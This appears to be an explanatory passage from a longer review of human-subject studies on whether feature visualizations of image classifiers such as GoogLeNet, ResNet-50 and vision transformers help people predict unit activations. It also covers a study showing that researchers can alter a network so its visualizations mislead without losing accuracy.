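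Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people reference pictures for one unit of GoogLeNet and asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. One photograph was among the unit's strongest activators and the other among its weakest, which made the task as easy as possible. With synthetic references, people were right 82 per cent of the time. With photographs that strongly activated the unit as references, they were right 92 per cent of the time, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster. Without references, they were close to chance (50 per cent).

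The synthetic pictures helped people predict the network's responses, but ordinary photographs helped more. The photographs had an advantage because they came from the same dataset as the test pictures, so people could sometimes match two similar scenes without knowing which part of the scene the unit responded to.

The study also checked two likely sources of bias. People with experience of such networks did no better than others. Units that researchers picked for their clear visualisations gave slightly better results than random units, but the difference was not statistically significant. Selection therefore mattered less here than for the penguins.

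A harder test is to predict the effect of changing a picture. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each, covering a different area in each copy with a square. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

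People recruited online were right 67 per cent of the time with synthetic references, 66 to 67 per cent with other kinds of reference, including photographs, and 60 per cent with none. People without references may have scored that high because they assumed that covering the main object would matter most. The synthetic pictures added about 7 percentage points over having no references, and there was no sign that they conveyed causes better than photographs did. Without the control group, the gain would have looked like 17 points over chance.

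### When people can answer by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another way such tests can overstate understanding. Many of these tests show pictures that activate a unit weakly next to pictures that activate it strongly. If the weakly activating pictures all show corn, a participant can reject a new photograph of corn without knowing what the unit responds to.

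To measure this, they replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the activation range, which contain almost no information about the unit. People should then have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer.

The new baselines reverse the ranking of the two networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, had tested nine models and found no benefit from larger models or more training data. In that study, the ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and the transformer 80 per cent. Measured from the new baselines, the transformer gained more, about 26 points compared with 23 for the ResNet-50.

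Elimination may also have raised the scores of 82 and 92 per cent in the study by Borowski and colleagues. In one condition, people saw only a single strongly activating picture, so they had no weak examples to use. Their scores were lower, but they still did better with a photograph (73 per cent) than with a synthetic picture (65 per cent). The drop may not be entirely due to the loss of elimination, because one picture also contains less information than nine.

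Colin and colleagues designed a test that participants could not answer by eliminating a wrong option. Participants saw a synthetic picture, nine photographs and heatmaps for one feature, then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. On a scale from 0 to 100, with chance at 50, scores for six vision transformers ranged from 71 to 86. People can therefore learn something useful about where a feature responds, although the test does not show how much the synthetic picture contributed. The test also uses another heatmap as the correct answer. When the researchers scored the same clicks with a different heatmap method, all the scores fell, but the models stayed in broadly the same order.

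### A clear picture of the wrong thing

A picture can be perfectly clear and still misrepresent the network. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this by altering GoogLeNet so that a unit that responded to feathers in photographs produced a visualisation of a donut. They added a small circuit that works as follows:

1. A detector decides whether the input is a photograph or an image from a visualisation search.
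2. For a photograph, the circuit passes on the signal from the feather unit and blocks the signal from a donut unit.
3. For a visualisation, it does the opposite, so the search follows the donut signal.

The detector was right 99.5 per cent of the time, because the search for a visualisation starts from noise and never produces images that look much like photographs. The researchers could rearrange the visualisations of the whole last layer in this way, or make a unit show the Mona Lisa. Altering all the visualisations in the last layer only reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A second method gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 almost the same visualisation, without any loss of accuracy.

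An ordinary network has no such circuit, but it may still process visualisations differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that the two produced in an unaltered GoogLeNet. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisation of a class was only about as similar to photographs of that class as photographs of other classes were. The similarity increased only in the last third. A picture can therefore activate the "cat" output without most of the processing that a photograph of a cat goes through.

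They also proved that, for a general neural network, knowing which inputs activate a unit most and least is not enough to predict its response to other inputs. For example, if every input must lie between 0 and 1, the four-weight model with weights (4, 2, 2, 1) has its highest score, 9, when all inputs are 1 and its lowest, 0, when all are 0. A model with weights (1, 2, 2, 4) has the same extremes, so visualisations of those extremes would be identical for both models. But the input (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 6 in the first model and 3 in the second, so it is closer to the maximum in the first and to the minimum in the second.

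This proof rules out a guarantee, but some predictions can still be useful, as the 82 per cent in the study by Borowski and colleagues shows. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

Making the pictures easier to recognise does not solve the problem. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) produced clearer visualisations by matching the activations that real photographs cause in the network. In a study, 58 people rated how well a picture fitted a given word, compared pictures with photographs, and described pictures in their own words. The new method did better than earlier ones on all three tasks. Görgün and colleagues point out that giving people the class name biases their ratings. But even descriptions written without the class name are judged by how well they fit the class, so an accurate picture of the horse classifier's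 watermark would score badly. The localisation tests have the same weakness.

People's confidence is also an unreliable guide. Colin and colleagues asked participants to describe features and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Their average confidence was highest, at 3.68, for features from DINOv2, a model trained without labels. Yet among the six models, DINOv2's features were the hardest to locate in new photographs, and people agreed least about what they showed.
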